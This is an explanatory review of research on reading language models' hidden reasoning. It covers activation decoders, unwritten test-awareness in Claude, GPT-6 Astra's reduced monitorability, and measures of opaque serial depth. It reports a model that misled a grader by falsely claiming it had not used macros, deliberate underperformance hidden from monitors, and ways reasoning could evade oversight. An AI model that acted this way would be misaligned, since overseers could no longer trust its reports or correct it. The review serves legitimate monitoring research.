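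A diagram could convey some kinds of content better than prose. A tree with a probability on each branch can show competing plans, a curve can show a belief about a quantity, and a picture of a chessboard is easier to read than a list of pieces. Diagrams help less when hundreds of features interact, since a page can show only two or three dimensions clearly. None of these experiments tried long descriptions or diagrams. Brauer and colleagues list distributions among the cases that their method leaves open. An experimenter could test either format by asking a reader to use it to predict how the network's answer will change when the problem is altered.

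### What makes private reasoning readable

Most of the readable cases share two features, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. The first is training that pushed the model towards the vocabulary. Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions, Ouro's training scored words at the end of every loop, and DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 learned almost everything from text. The second is a task whose steps have names, such as a number, a city or an animal.

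Results from a small looped model suggest that having a token for each intermediate step is not enough to make the steps readable. Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, trained a 30-million-parameter model on artificial facts linking 200 entities. The model answered questions of up to ten steps almost perfectly, and every intermediate step was an entity with its own token. Yet these entities never reached the top of the vocabulary readout at any stage. Liang and colleagues could read such steps in a similar task. Position may explain part of the difference. In one of Liang and colleagues' designs, the intermediate results moved along the input positions, so a readout taken only where the answer appears would have missed them.

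Both conditions could weaken as developers rely more on latent reasoning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe expect that reading latent states through the vocabulary may not work for models that learn latent reasoning during their initial training and have less written reasoning to imitate.

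## Observations of frontier models: hidden states and written reasoning

The largest commercial models are harder to study than small models solving puzzles with known steps. Outsiders cannot read their hidden states, and even their developers don't know for certain what those states contain. In 2026, Anthropic used a verbal decoder to look for unwritten suspicions in its Claude models, and OpenAI measured how much less its new model revealed in its written reasoning.

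### Unwritten suspicion of being tested

Before releasing a model, Anthropic puts it in simulated situations where it could do harm. In one, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds compromising information it could use to blackmail the engineer. If the model recognises the situation as a test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they might also suspect one without mentioning it.

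Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for suspicions that Claude Opus 4.6 had not written down. They used a natural language autoencoder, in which one model describes an activation in words and a second model can rebuild the activation from that description. In one run of the blackmail test, Claude behaved well and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but one description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

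To measure how common this was, the researchers generated descriptions for 50 random positions in the model's replies in each transcript. Another model judged whether any description referred to a test, and one was enough to count the transcript. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge 97% of the time.

By this measure, Anthropic found signs of suspicion in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions during coding, such as deleting important files, although the model never expressed suspicion in writing. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% for real conversations on claude.ai. The decoder also flagged two of 50 transcripts (4%) from Anthropic's own use of its coding tool, but both were conversations about designing tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treated this 4% as a rough error rate. Measured awareness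 was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model had written nothing about being tested.

The gap between tests and real use could just mean that the decoder recognises test questions. The description "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as a sign of awareness, but a model can notice a familiar format without concluding that it is being tested. The researchers therefore ran two further checks.

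In the first, they computed the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that said it was being tested and on a similar prompt that did not. Adding this difference at every layer raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered awareness on all six. The reduction is more informative because adding the difference puts content into the activations for the decoder to find.

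In the second check, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic. One multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance. However, the same pattern would appear if the verbalizer recovered the prompt and judged for itself whether it looked like a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this explanation is less likely because the verbalizer receives one activation instead of the whole text, but they call this speculation.

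### What the percentages leave open

The checks make it likely that the decoder responds to something related to test awareness. They do not show that Claude believed it was being tested in 16% of the runs, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against reading the figures that way. The rate depends heavily on how many positions are checked. If every position had the same independent chance of a positive description, a rate of 16% over 50 positions would mean a 0.35% chance at each, and checking 200 positions would flag about half of the runs.

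The true rate also depends on how often the decoder misses a suspicion. Let $a$ be the share of runs in which the model really has one, $s$ the chance that the decoder flags such a run, and $f$ the chance that it flags a run without one. The measured rate $m$ is then

$$m = s\,a + f\,(1-a), \qquad\text{so}\qquad a=\frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

With $m=0.16$ and $f=0.04$, the true rate would be 12.5% if the decoder caught every suspicion and 75% if it caught one in five. Measuring $s$, the share of suspicions it catches, requires runs in which somebody knows what the model suspected, and nobody knows this for suspicions the model did not write down. Observing a deployed model can therefore show that its states contain something it did not write, but not how much the decoder missed.

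The model's written suspicions offer a partial check on the decoder. In the blackmail test, the model wrote that it suspected a test in more runs than the decoder flagged. One reason is that 50 positions are a small sample of a reply with thousands of tokens. But the decoder's descriptions did not mention the suspicion even at positions right next to where the model wrote it.

According to akulakov's *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, Anthropic found unwritten awareness in about 29% of test sessions with Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. Comparing this figure with those for Opus 4.6 would be risky unless the tests and the counting rule were the same.

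### Unwritten content that affects the answer

An experiment with random numbers gives better evidence that unwritten content can matter. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with and without a formula in the system prompt that rewarded even numbers. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but when the formula was present it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The autoencoder's descriptions did mention the reward, along with a suspicion that this might be a test of alignment.

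The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activation at the end of the formula and steered the model with the difference, as they had done to replace the rabbit in the carrot couplet. The model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. In the couplet, the edited description contained the new rhyme, so the edit might only have made that word more likely. The edit to the reward did not contain a number for the model to produce, so it probably changed how the model represented the situation.

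However, small changes to the prompt alter how often Opus 4.6 gives even numbers, and the result does not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

A case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview is closer to what an overseer would worry about. The model was instructed to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a variable to its script stating that it had not. The autoencoder's descriptions presented the variable as a way to mislead a grader, but the model's written output contained no such reasoning. A careful reader of the script could have caught the false statement. The descriptions added an account of the motive, which is much harder to verify.

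### GPT-6 Astra

In ordinary transformers, written reasoning is part of the computation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that information can return from a later layer to an earlier one only through text, so the longest chains of computation have to pass through it. Recurrent-depth models can also return information through their loops, without writing it as text.

This is why *The Information* caused alarm in September 2026 when it reported, based on an anonymous source, that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth. According to Hashim, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny this but replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". For instance, if GPT-4 had 100 layers, a model with the same number that ran half of them three times would have a depth of 200, just within that limit. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and could do little in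 a single step, so Hashim takes the reply to mean that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning.

But we can't tell from a limit on depth how much a model accomplishes within it. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra competition mathematics problems to solve without written reasoning, and estimated how long humans would need for problems that the model solves half the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. Even so, the increase is nearly ninefold, large enough that a good part of it could be real.

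OpenAI also found that monitorability fell substantially. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict properties of a model's behaviour from what the observer can read. In these tests, Astra performs a task, and a second model is given Astra's written reasoning, its actions, or both. The second model then answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint influenced Astra's answer or whether Astra cheated on a coding problem.

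A monitor that saw only the reasoning did worse for Astra than for Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Much of the difference arose because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing at all. When OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning of equal length, the gap largely closed in several tests but not in two others. In those two, a change that the experimenters had made to the task shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification, so a monitor could read all of it and still not learn what had influenced the answer. Astra's actions, however, were somewhat more revealing than Sol's.

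OpenAI separately measured how well models can control their written reasoning when instructed to, for example by using only lowercase letters. It considers this ability undesirable because a model that can control its reasoning could also leave out whatever a monitor is looking for. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, Astra was asked a history question and told to think about something else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. The text plainly had nothing to do with how the model found the answer, but recalling one fact takes little reasoning, so the example is not evidence of a long private chain of thought.

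As recently as March 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. In its tests of Astra, the model could hide deliberate underperformance when told to, and OpenAI doubts it could reliably catch a model that did this without being told to. Monitors were much better at detecting sabotage when they had access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

OpenAI saw no sign of hidden encoding, in which ordinary-looking text secretly carries other reasoning. In one test, it asked Astra to work covertly on mathematics problems that Astra cannot solve without writing, and a monitor with full access detected this every time. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that Astra can do without written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a long commentary on the system card, objects that written reasoning can help with a forbidden task without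 revealing it. For example, someone plotting a revolution can use a notebook that the secret police will read, as long as it contains only train times and the price of eggs. This objection to OpenAI's inference is sound, but it does not undermine the finding about hidden encoding.

### Disagreement about the cause

OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture do not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. It is also fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it during training. It found that this control increased along with the ability to solve problems without written reasoning. OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributes the fall in monitorability to a jump in intelligence.

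*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that capability explains much of the fall but doubts that it explains all of it. Its estimate based on Astra's general ability was 5 to 9 minutes on the mathematics test, but the result was 30.9. It also notes that Astra's reasoning became more controllable during reinforcement learning, although OpenAI had earlier found that such training made models' reasoning less controllable. Recurrent depth might have contributed, as might training data about how companies monitor their models.

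This evidence doesn't establish whether the break in the trend came from loops or from greater capability. The most direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether they have loops, and compare them. The answer matters because a company could remove the loops if they were the cause, but could hardly avoid a side effect of greater capability.

Models don't need loops to reason without writing out their steps, since DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 did so while outputting rows of dots. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, which suggests that the trend is not confined to OpenAI. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi notes that Anthropic found stronger covert capabilities in Mythos 5.2, but not strong enough to change its conclusion that the risk is low.

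Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. The finding covers only suspicions that the model expressed, so it cannot show whether unexpressed ones have become more or less common.

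### Whether to give up written reasoning

The decline has sharpened a dispute over what should come after reading the text. One view is that methods for reading internal states should take over. Its supporters can point out that written reasoning was never a complete record. akulakov calls it an output format shaped by training, not a window into the model's thinking. Even a model that stops writing out its reasoning still needs activations to compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a verbalizer might report honestly even if the model it reads would not, because training rewards the verbalizer for describing the activation as fully as possible. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) likewise concludes that auditors need techniques beyond examining the chain of thought, though the company still wants to preserve it.

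The opposing view is that developers should not give up any readable channel before its replacement works. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI depends on reading the chain of thought and has no promising backup. OpenAI also uses Astra's written reasoning as evidence that the model is well aligned, but that evidence is weaker if the reasoning has become less informative. The paper also warns of a race in which each company abandons readable reasoning because it believes its competitors already have, and would support rules to prevent this if necessary.

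Hashim reports that some critics object to even small steps in this direction because they want a firm norm against trading monitorability for performance. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that the news about recurrent depth, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Pachocki's reply did not fully satisfy these critics. A limit on depth addresses the claim that Astra already thinks mainly in neuralese, but not the worry about where more small steps will lead.

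The two sides agree on more than this suggests. OpenAI has said it will not accept a further loss of monitoring beyond some limit without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. Its critics expect reading the chain of thought to become harder whatever anyone does. They mainly disagree about how much of the loss developers could avoid, and how good a replacement for monitoring has to be before developers stop trying to preserve it.

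The evidence from Claude favours keeping written reasoning for now. A decoder that misses suspicions the model has written down is not ready to replace reading that reasoning, and verbalizers are still unreliable in audits and expensive to run. But keeping written reasoning will not reveal the reasoning that Astra and Mythos 5.2 no longer need to write down, so better decoders are needed either way.

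Written reasoning also helps researchers develop those decoders. Cooney and colleagues used it to establish what the models they had trained to lie believed, and in the blackmail test it revealed suspicions that the autoencoder had missed. If models stopped writing their reasoning, researchers would lose one of the few independent records they can check a decoder against.

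## What measurement programmes measure and what they can promise

Researchers now measure three things that bear on hidden reasoning: how much a model could compute without writing anything readable, how much an observer can learn from what the model does write, and how often a decoder is right about the model's hidden states. Only the third tests decoders directly, but the first also depends on what decoders can read.

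### Counting the steps between readable points

A model's opaque serial depth is the longest chain of computation it can run without a readable step. The number of layers is only a rough guide to this depth, because a layer in one design can do much more than a layer in another. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts elementary operations instead.

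They treat a network as a circuit of gates. Each gate combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. Gates that don't depend on each other's results can run at the same time. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Adding four numbers takes three additions but a depth of only 2, because the circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the two totals. Adding $n$ numbers takes a depth of $\log_2 n$, rounded up.

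Their worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, for a depth of 2.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies four numbers by weights (1), adds the results (2) and applies ReLU (1), for a depth of 4.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds the results (2), for a depth of 3.

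The total is 9. For a language model, the researcher also marks the readable points in the computation and counts only the longest path between them. In an ordinary transformer, every written token is a readable point, so a model can write ten thousand tokens of reasoning and its opaque depth will still be no greater than that of a single pass through its layers.

Strictly, the depth is that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, within a size limit that rules out a giant table of every input and its output. Finding that circuit for a real network is probably infeasible, so researchers follow the network's own operations and report an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues did this by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, with $T$ as the number of tokens in the context:

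| Model | Formula for the bound | Bound at the longest context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | $4{,}370 + 8\log_2 T$ | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | $6{,}036 + 10\log_2 T$ | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | $8{,}482 + 16\log_2 T$ | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$ | 11,662 |

Doubling the context adds only 20 steps to the bound for the largest model. The researchers also released a program that calculates such bounds in seconds, but its bounds are about 28% higher because it misses some ways to shorten the circuit.

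The design of a model matters much more than the length of its context:

| Design | What the depth grows with |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Number of layers, and slowly with context length and activation size |
| Recurrent network that passes a state from token to token | Number of layers plus number of tokens |
| Transformer with latent tokens in place of written reasoning | Depth of one pass times number of latent tokens |
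| Model that stores activations and reuses them in later conversations | No fixed limit |

If Gemma 3 1B ran 100 latent steps before writing a word, its bound would rise from 4,490 to about 449,000.

A low bound offers some assurance, because a model must write something down if a task needs more sequential steps than the bound allows. But nobody knows how many steps it takes to plan a deception, and 11,662 may be enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that shallow circuits cannot solve some planning problems. That work concerns how depth must grow as problems get larger, and doesn't show how large a problem a particular model can handle. The bound also doesn't limit parallel work, such as the sums that DeepSeek V3 did while processing a row of dots.

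### One model with two depths

Google's DiffusionGemma has a small opaque depth only if its intermediate states count as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model, which adapts Gemma 4 26B A4B, generates text. It starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, rather than writing from left to right. For every position, it passes a provisional token to the next revision, along with an average of all token embeddings weighted by the model's current probabilities. If the model gives "hare" a probability of 60% and "rabbit" 40%, the average is 0.6 times the embedding of "hare" plus 0.4 times that of "rabbit".

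If these averages count as unreadable, the longest opaque path runs through all 48 revisions and the bound is 608,016, which is 28.6 times the corresponding Gemma 4 model's 21,235. If they count as readable, the path ends after one revision and the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma's. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which would reduce the larger bound to about a third, but the gap would still be wide.

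Engels and colleagues therefore tested whether the averages are readable. They kept only the tokens with probability above 3% at each position and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. The model did as well as before on benchmarks in coding, mathematics and science. Keeping only the eight most likely tokens worked equally well.

They then examined these tokens in the model's responses to 800 prompts from real users. A token counted as explained if it matched the final token at the same position or up to ten places away, or was among the 50 tokens most similar to one of those final tokens. With the 3% cutoff, more than 85% of tokens were explained even in the first revisions. Many of the eight most likely tokens were unexplained, especially in late revisions, when the model had settled on one token and the other seven were probably noise. Engels and colleagues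 say they cannot rule out that the unexplained tokens carry reasoning.

This is good evidence that the averages are mostly drafts of the coming text. The test is somewhat generous, since up to 1,071 different tokens would count as a match at any position (21 positions with 51 tokens each). They are a small part of the vocabulary but probably include common words and punctuation that would match by chance. The cutoff also preserved the exact probabilities of the tokens it kept, which could carry information that a list of tokens leaves out. The figure of 1.1 is therefore reasonable but depends on a judgement. Engels and colleagues also warn that it may not apply to later models. They note that DiffusionGemma's design pushes its states towards the vocabulary, and that a different design or much more reinforcement learning could make a model's states opaque.

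Reading the intermediate states can reveal steps that the finished text omits, and the order in which the model took them. In one task, the model had to continue a series of numbers in which each term depends on earlier ones, but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later terms, and then replaced it. In another, it had to say how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 before giving its reasoning. It first wrote 9, filled in the reasoning, and then changed the answer to 8.

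Engels and colleagues' figures also complicate the comparison of depth between mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, and dense models, which use all of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concluded that mixture-of-experts models probably have less depth. Their program gave an upper bound on depth of 4,096 for one such model and 11,268 for the dense Gemma 3 12B, but the first had only 28 layers and the second had 48. In Engels and colleagues' figures for the Gemma 4 family, the mixture-of-experts model has the higher bound, at 21,235, compared with 13,750 for a slightly larger dense model. All of these are upper bounds, so some of the differences may come from the calculation rather than the models.

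### A version that can be settled before training

Experiments on a finished model come too late for a company that is deciding whether to train it. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a November study from the nonprofit Redwood Research, therefore replace the test of readability with rules about how developers build the model. A step counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

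- The model's initial training taught it to produce material there that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- The model can output only tokens that it learned in this training, not activations or newly invented symbols.
- The developers have not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data.

The resulting measure is called NLS depth, for "natural-language-rooted" (NL) and "separated" (S). The third condition excludes the output of natural language autoencoders trained intensively to pack information into descriptions. Without this condition, a company could make a latent reasoning model look shallow by having it encode its activations as words and then decode them. The private codes in Dingeto's experiments suggest that this is a real possibility.

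The rules sometimes conflict with experimental results. Blends of several embeddings do not count as readable, so on a strict reading DiffusionGemma would keep its larger depth, although most of what it passes on seems to be drafts. A written chain of thought still counts as readable even after reinforcement learning has turned it into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept that their measure ignores such changes, because nobody can predict them from the design.

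For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, activations of $d$ numbers and a context of $S$ tokens, they give the approximation

$$\text{NLS depth}\approx L\left(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\right)$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers, activations of 5,376 numbers and a maximum context of 131,072 tokens, so the estimate is 62 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,332. This is less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound for the same network. The two versions allow different gates, and Sheffield and colleagues' can compute any function of two 32-bit values in one step. A depth is therefore meaningful mainly in comparison with another depth calculated in the same way, and they recommend reporting the depth of a secret design as a multiple of a public one's.

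No open model that reasons in writing has an NLS depth above 17,000, and this maximum has grown slowly in recent years. A model that fed its activations back throughout a long context would far exceed it. Looping is harder to classify, since a model that runs 60 layers twice is about as deep as an ordinary 120-layer model. But Sheffield and colleagues point out that doubling the depth by looping would equal years of ordinary growth. They think GPT-6 Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's earlier models.

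The measure has known faults. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets a high figure because of a long series of very small calculations, which Sheffield and colleagues regard as a flaw in their definition. The measure would also hardly change if a group of deeply recurrent models switched from exchanging text to exchanging activations. Sheffield and colleagues propose using it alongside tests of what a monitor can find out, not to replace them.

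### Monitorability

In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a framework for such tests in *Monitoring Monitorability*, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. As in the tests of Astra, a second model acts as the monitor and has to identify something the experimenters already know. The evaluations are of three kinds:

- In intervention evaluations, the experimenters change some prompts, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to say whether they did so in this case.
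- In process evaluations, the model solves a problem that requires a particular step, such as using a certain theorem, and the monitor has to identify that step.
- In outcome-property evaluations, the monitor has to predict a property of the response. If a coding task is impossible but the solution passes the tests, for example, the model must have cheated.

The score that Engels and colleagues report is the product of two rates:

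$$\text{G-mean}^2=\text{share of positive cases caught}\times\text{share of negative cases passed}$$

A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest solutions scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every solution catches all the cheating but clears none of the honest solutions, so it scores 0.

On these evaluations, DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 were about equally monitorable. But DiffusionGemma writes blocks in order, and its responses usually covered several, so much of its reasoning took place in finished text. The comparison provides less evidence about what happens within a single block, where the model used and then erased the digit 3.

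Researchers can score how visible a behaviour is only if it occurs, so a model that behaves well in every test provides no evidence about whether its misbehaviour would be visible. Engels and colleagues left out five intervention datasets because at least one of the models hardly reacted to the change. They also left out the only publicly available outcome-property dataset because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on it.

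A low score can also mean either that the chain of thought doesn't contain the answer or that it contains the answer in a form the monitor doesn't understand. Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor, so a model can become harder to monitor just by writing less. Above all, a score applies only to the property that the monitor had to identify, so success at detecting hints is weak evidence that a monitor can detect motives.

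Most of these evaluations do not test a model that is trying to evade the monitor. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend adding stress tests, in which researchers search for prompts that let a model complete a task without revealing how. In earlier experiments with tasks that require written reasoning, models struggled to hide how they completed the task. But transformers can in principle hide messages in ordinary-looking text so well that no practical test would detect them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that training a model to hide messages this way would eventually work.

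The same approach could help decide which states to count as readable when calculating depth. An experimenter would replace the chain of thought with a decoder's descriptions of the states and check which questions the monitor could still answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest this kind of question answering as one criterion, and the kind of training that shaped the state as another. Opaque serial depth therefore depends partly on the decoder, and a better decoder could lower it without any change to the network.

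### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test measures a decoder's accuracy on states whose content the experimenters know. The secret-word game provides such states, and Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp chose it partly because no judge has to grade the answers. The game was also neither too easy nor too hard for the four oracles, which were right on 17% to 65% of samples. On the test of whether a model knows the user's gender, oracles were almost always right, which leaves too few errors to study.

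A model with a planted motive, as in the auditing game, is a more realistic target, but the result depends on both the decoder and the auditor's skill. Dingeto's template stories allow the strictest checks, but they are much simpler than ordinary text, and the models that process them are small.

Success on planted content may not carry over to content that nobody planted, partly because researchers can use the test to choose settings. For three of the four oracles, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp picked the layer that gave the highest accuracy on the secret-word task. With Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 41% three quarters of the way through the network and 6% halfway through. Someone looking for an unknown motive could not choose a layer this way and might well choose the less accurate one.

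Planted content may also be unusually easy to find. Experimenters choose secrets they can name, and they often plant a secret with text that describes it or with training devoted almost entirely to it. A motive that emerged during ordinary training might be spread over many states or have no short description. But a model trained specifically to conceal something could be harder to read than one that merely leaves it out.

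Researchers can sometimes confirm a decoder's output about content they did not plant. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did so when they traced Claude's unexpected replies in Russian to badly translated training examples. Because such checks start from the decoder's output, they can show that the decoder is sometimes right about such content, but not how much it misses.

Models may also behave differently in tests than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that developers have to rely on proxies because they cannot test a model in every possible situation. In one comparison, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests, which surprised the researchers. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests helped to compare models even though the rates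 differed. Similarly, a known-answer test could help to choose the better of two decoders without showing how often either would be wrong in use.

### From error rates to promises

Even an accurately measured error rate can be misleading if the content is rare. Suppose a decoder catches 90% of deceptive states and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and 1 state in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million states, 100 are deceptive and the decoder catches 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless states. The share of alarms that are correct is

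$$\frac{90}{90+9{,}999}\approx 0.9\%$$

so more than 99% of its alarms are false. The same decoder would have a G-mean² of 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.89, which looks excellent, because that score does not depend on how rare the cases are.

For half of its alarms to be correct, the decoder would have to flag at most 0.009% of harmless states, about one in 11,000. A second check can achieve nearly as much. If another decoder with the same error rates examined every alarm, and its errors were independent of the first one's, 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones would remain. Independence is a strong assumption, because two verbalizers that both start as copies of the same network may well misread the same states.

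The second calculation concerns a decoder that has not failed yet. Suppose it finds the planted content in all 300 of 300 trials. Its true miss rate $p$ could still be above zero, since a decoder that rarely fails can easily pass 300 trials. The highest miss rate compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 1.0\%$$

If the true miss rate were above 1%, 300 successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a miss. A single miss in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

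The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases the decoder will meet in use. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp's 6,000 samples for each method and oracle come from 20 secret words, each combined with 100 prompts and three questions. They provide a lot of evidence about those 20 words, but much less about a new one. If an oracle's success depended entirely on the word, even a perfect result would amount to 20 independent trials, and the limit on the miss rate for new words would be about 14%. Testing more secret words would not give a limit on the miss rate for motives, however many were tested.

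Demonstrating a low false-alarm rate also takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that a decoder flags at most 0.009% of harmless states, researchers would need to test it on about 33,000 harmless states without a single false alarm. They would have to know that those states were harmless, which is hard to establish for states from real use.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that the team now favours research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Translating internal activity into text has been easier, and Anthropic now runs monitors built on tools that do this on models in use. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be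 a primary line of defence.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems and measuring progress by experiment (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). This makes tests of decoders more important, because a team that can't predict a decoder's failures from a complete understanding of the network has to estimate the failure rate from cases with known answers.

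Lindsey describes two uses for these tools, which place quite different demands on a decoder. One is monitoring models for unwritten misaligned reasoning, which may be very rare. The other is investigating known incidents, such as attacks on real computer systems or attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators can look at a small number of suspicious states. If half of those states were deceptive, about 99% of the alarms from the decoder with a 1% false-alarm rate would be correct. The tools may therefore be good enough for investigations well before they are good enough for automatic monitoring.

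### Claims that a programme can and cannot support

A measurement programme can support claims of these kinds:

- A particular decoder, reading a stated layer of a stated version of a model, detects a stated kind of content with measured miss and false-alarm rates, each with a margin of error.
- A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, or a decoder's descriptions of its states, identifies a stated property with measured accuracy on a stated set of tasks.
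- A model's opaque serial depth is at most a certain multiple of a known model's, given a stated rule for what counts as readable.
- A decoder's error rates still hold after further training, provided that the developer has repeated the tests. Probes can become almost useless within 1,500 steps of training, and OpenAI warns that evidence which justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

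It cannot support these:

- The decoder reports everything that a state contains. Known-answer tests cover only content that somebody thought to include.
- A state contains nothing hidden because the decoder found nothing. The miss rate for unknown kinds of content is itself unknown.
- The error rates apply to a network whose training rewarded it for misleading the decoder, unless the tests included such networks.
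- A model with a low opaque serial depth has no hidden motive. A motive may take very few steps to act on, or may already be present in the weights before the computation begins.
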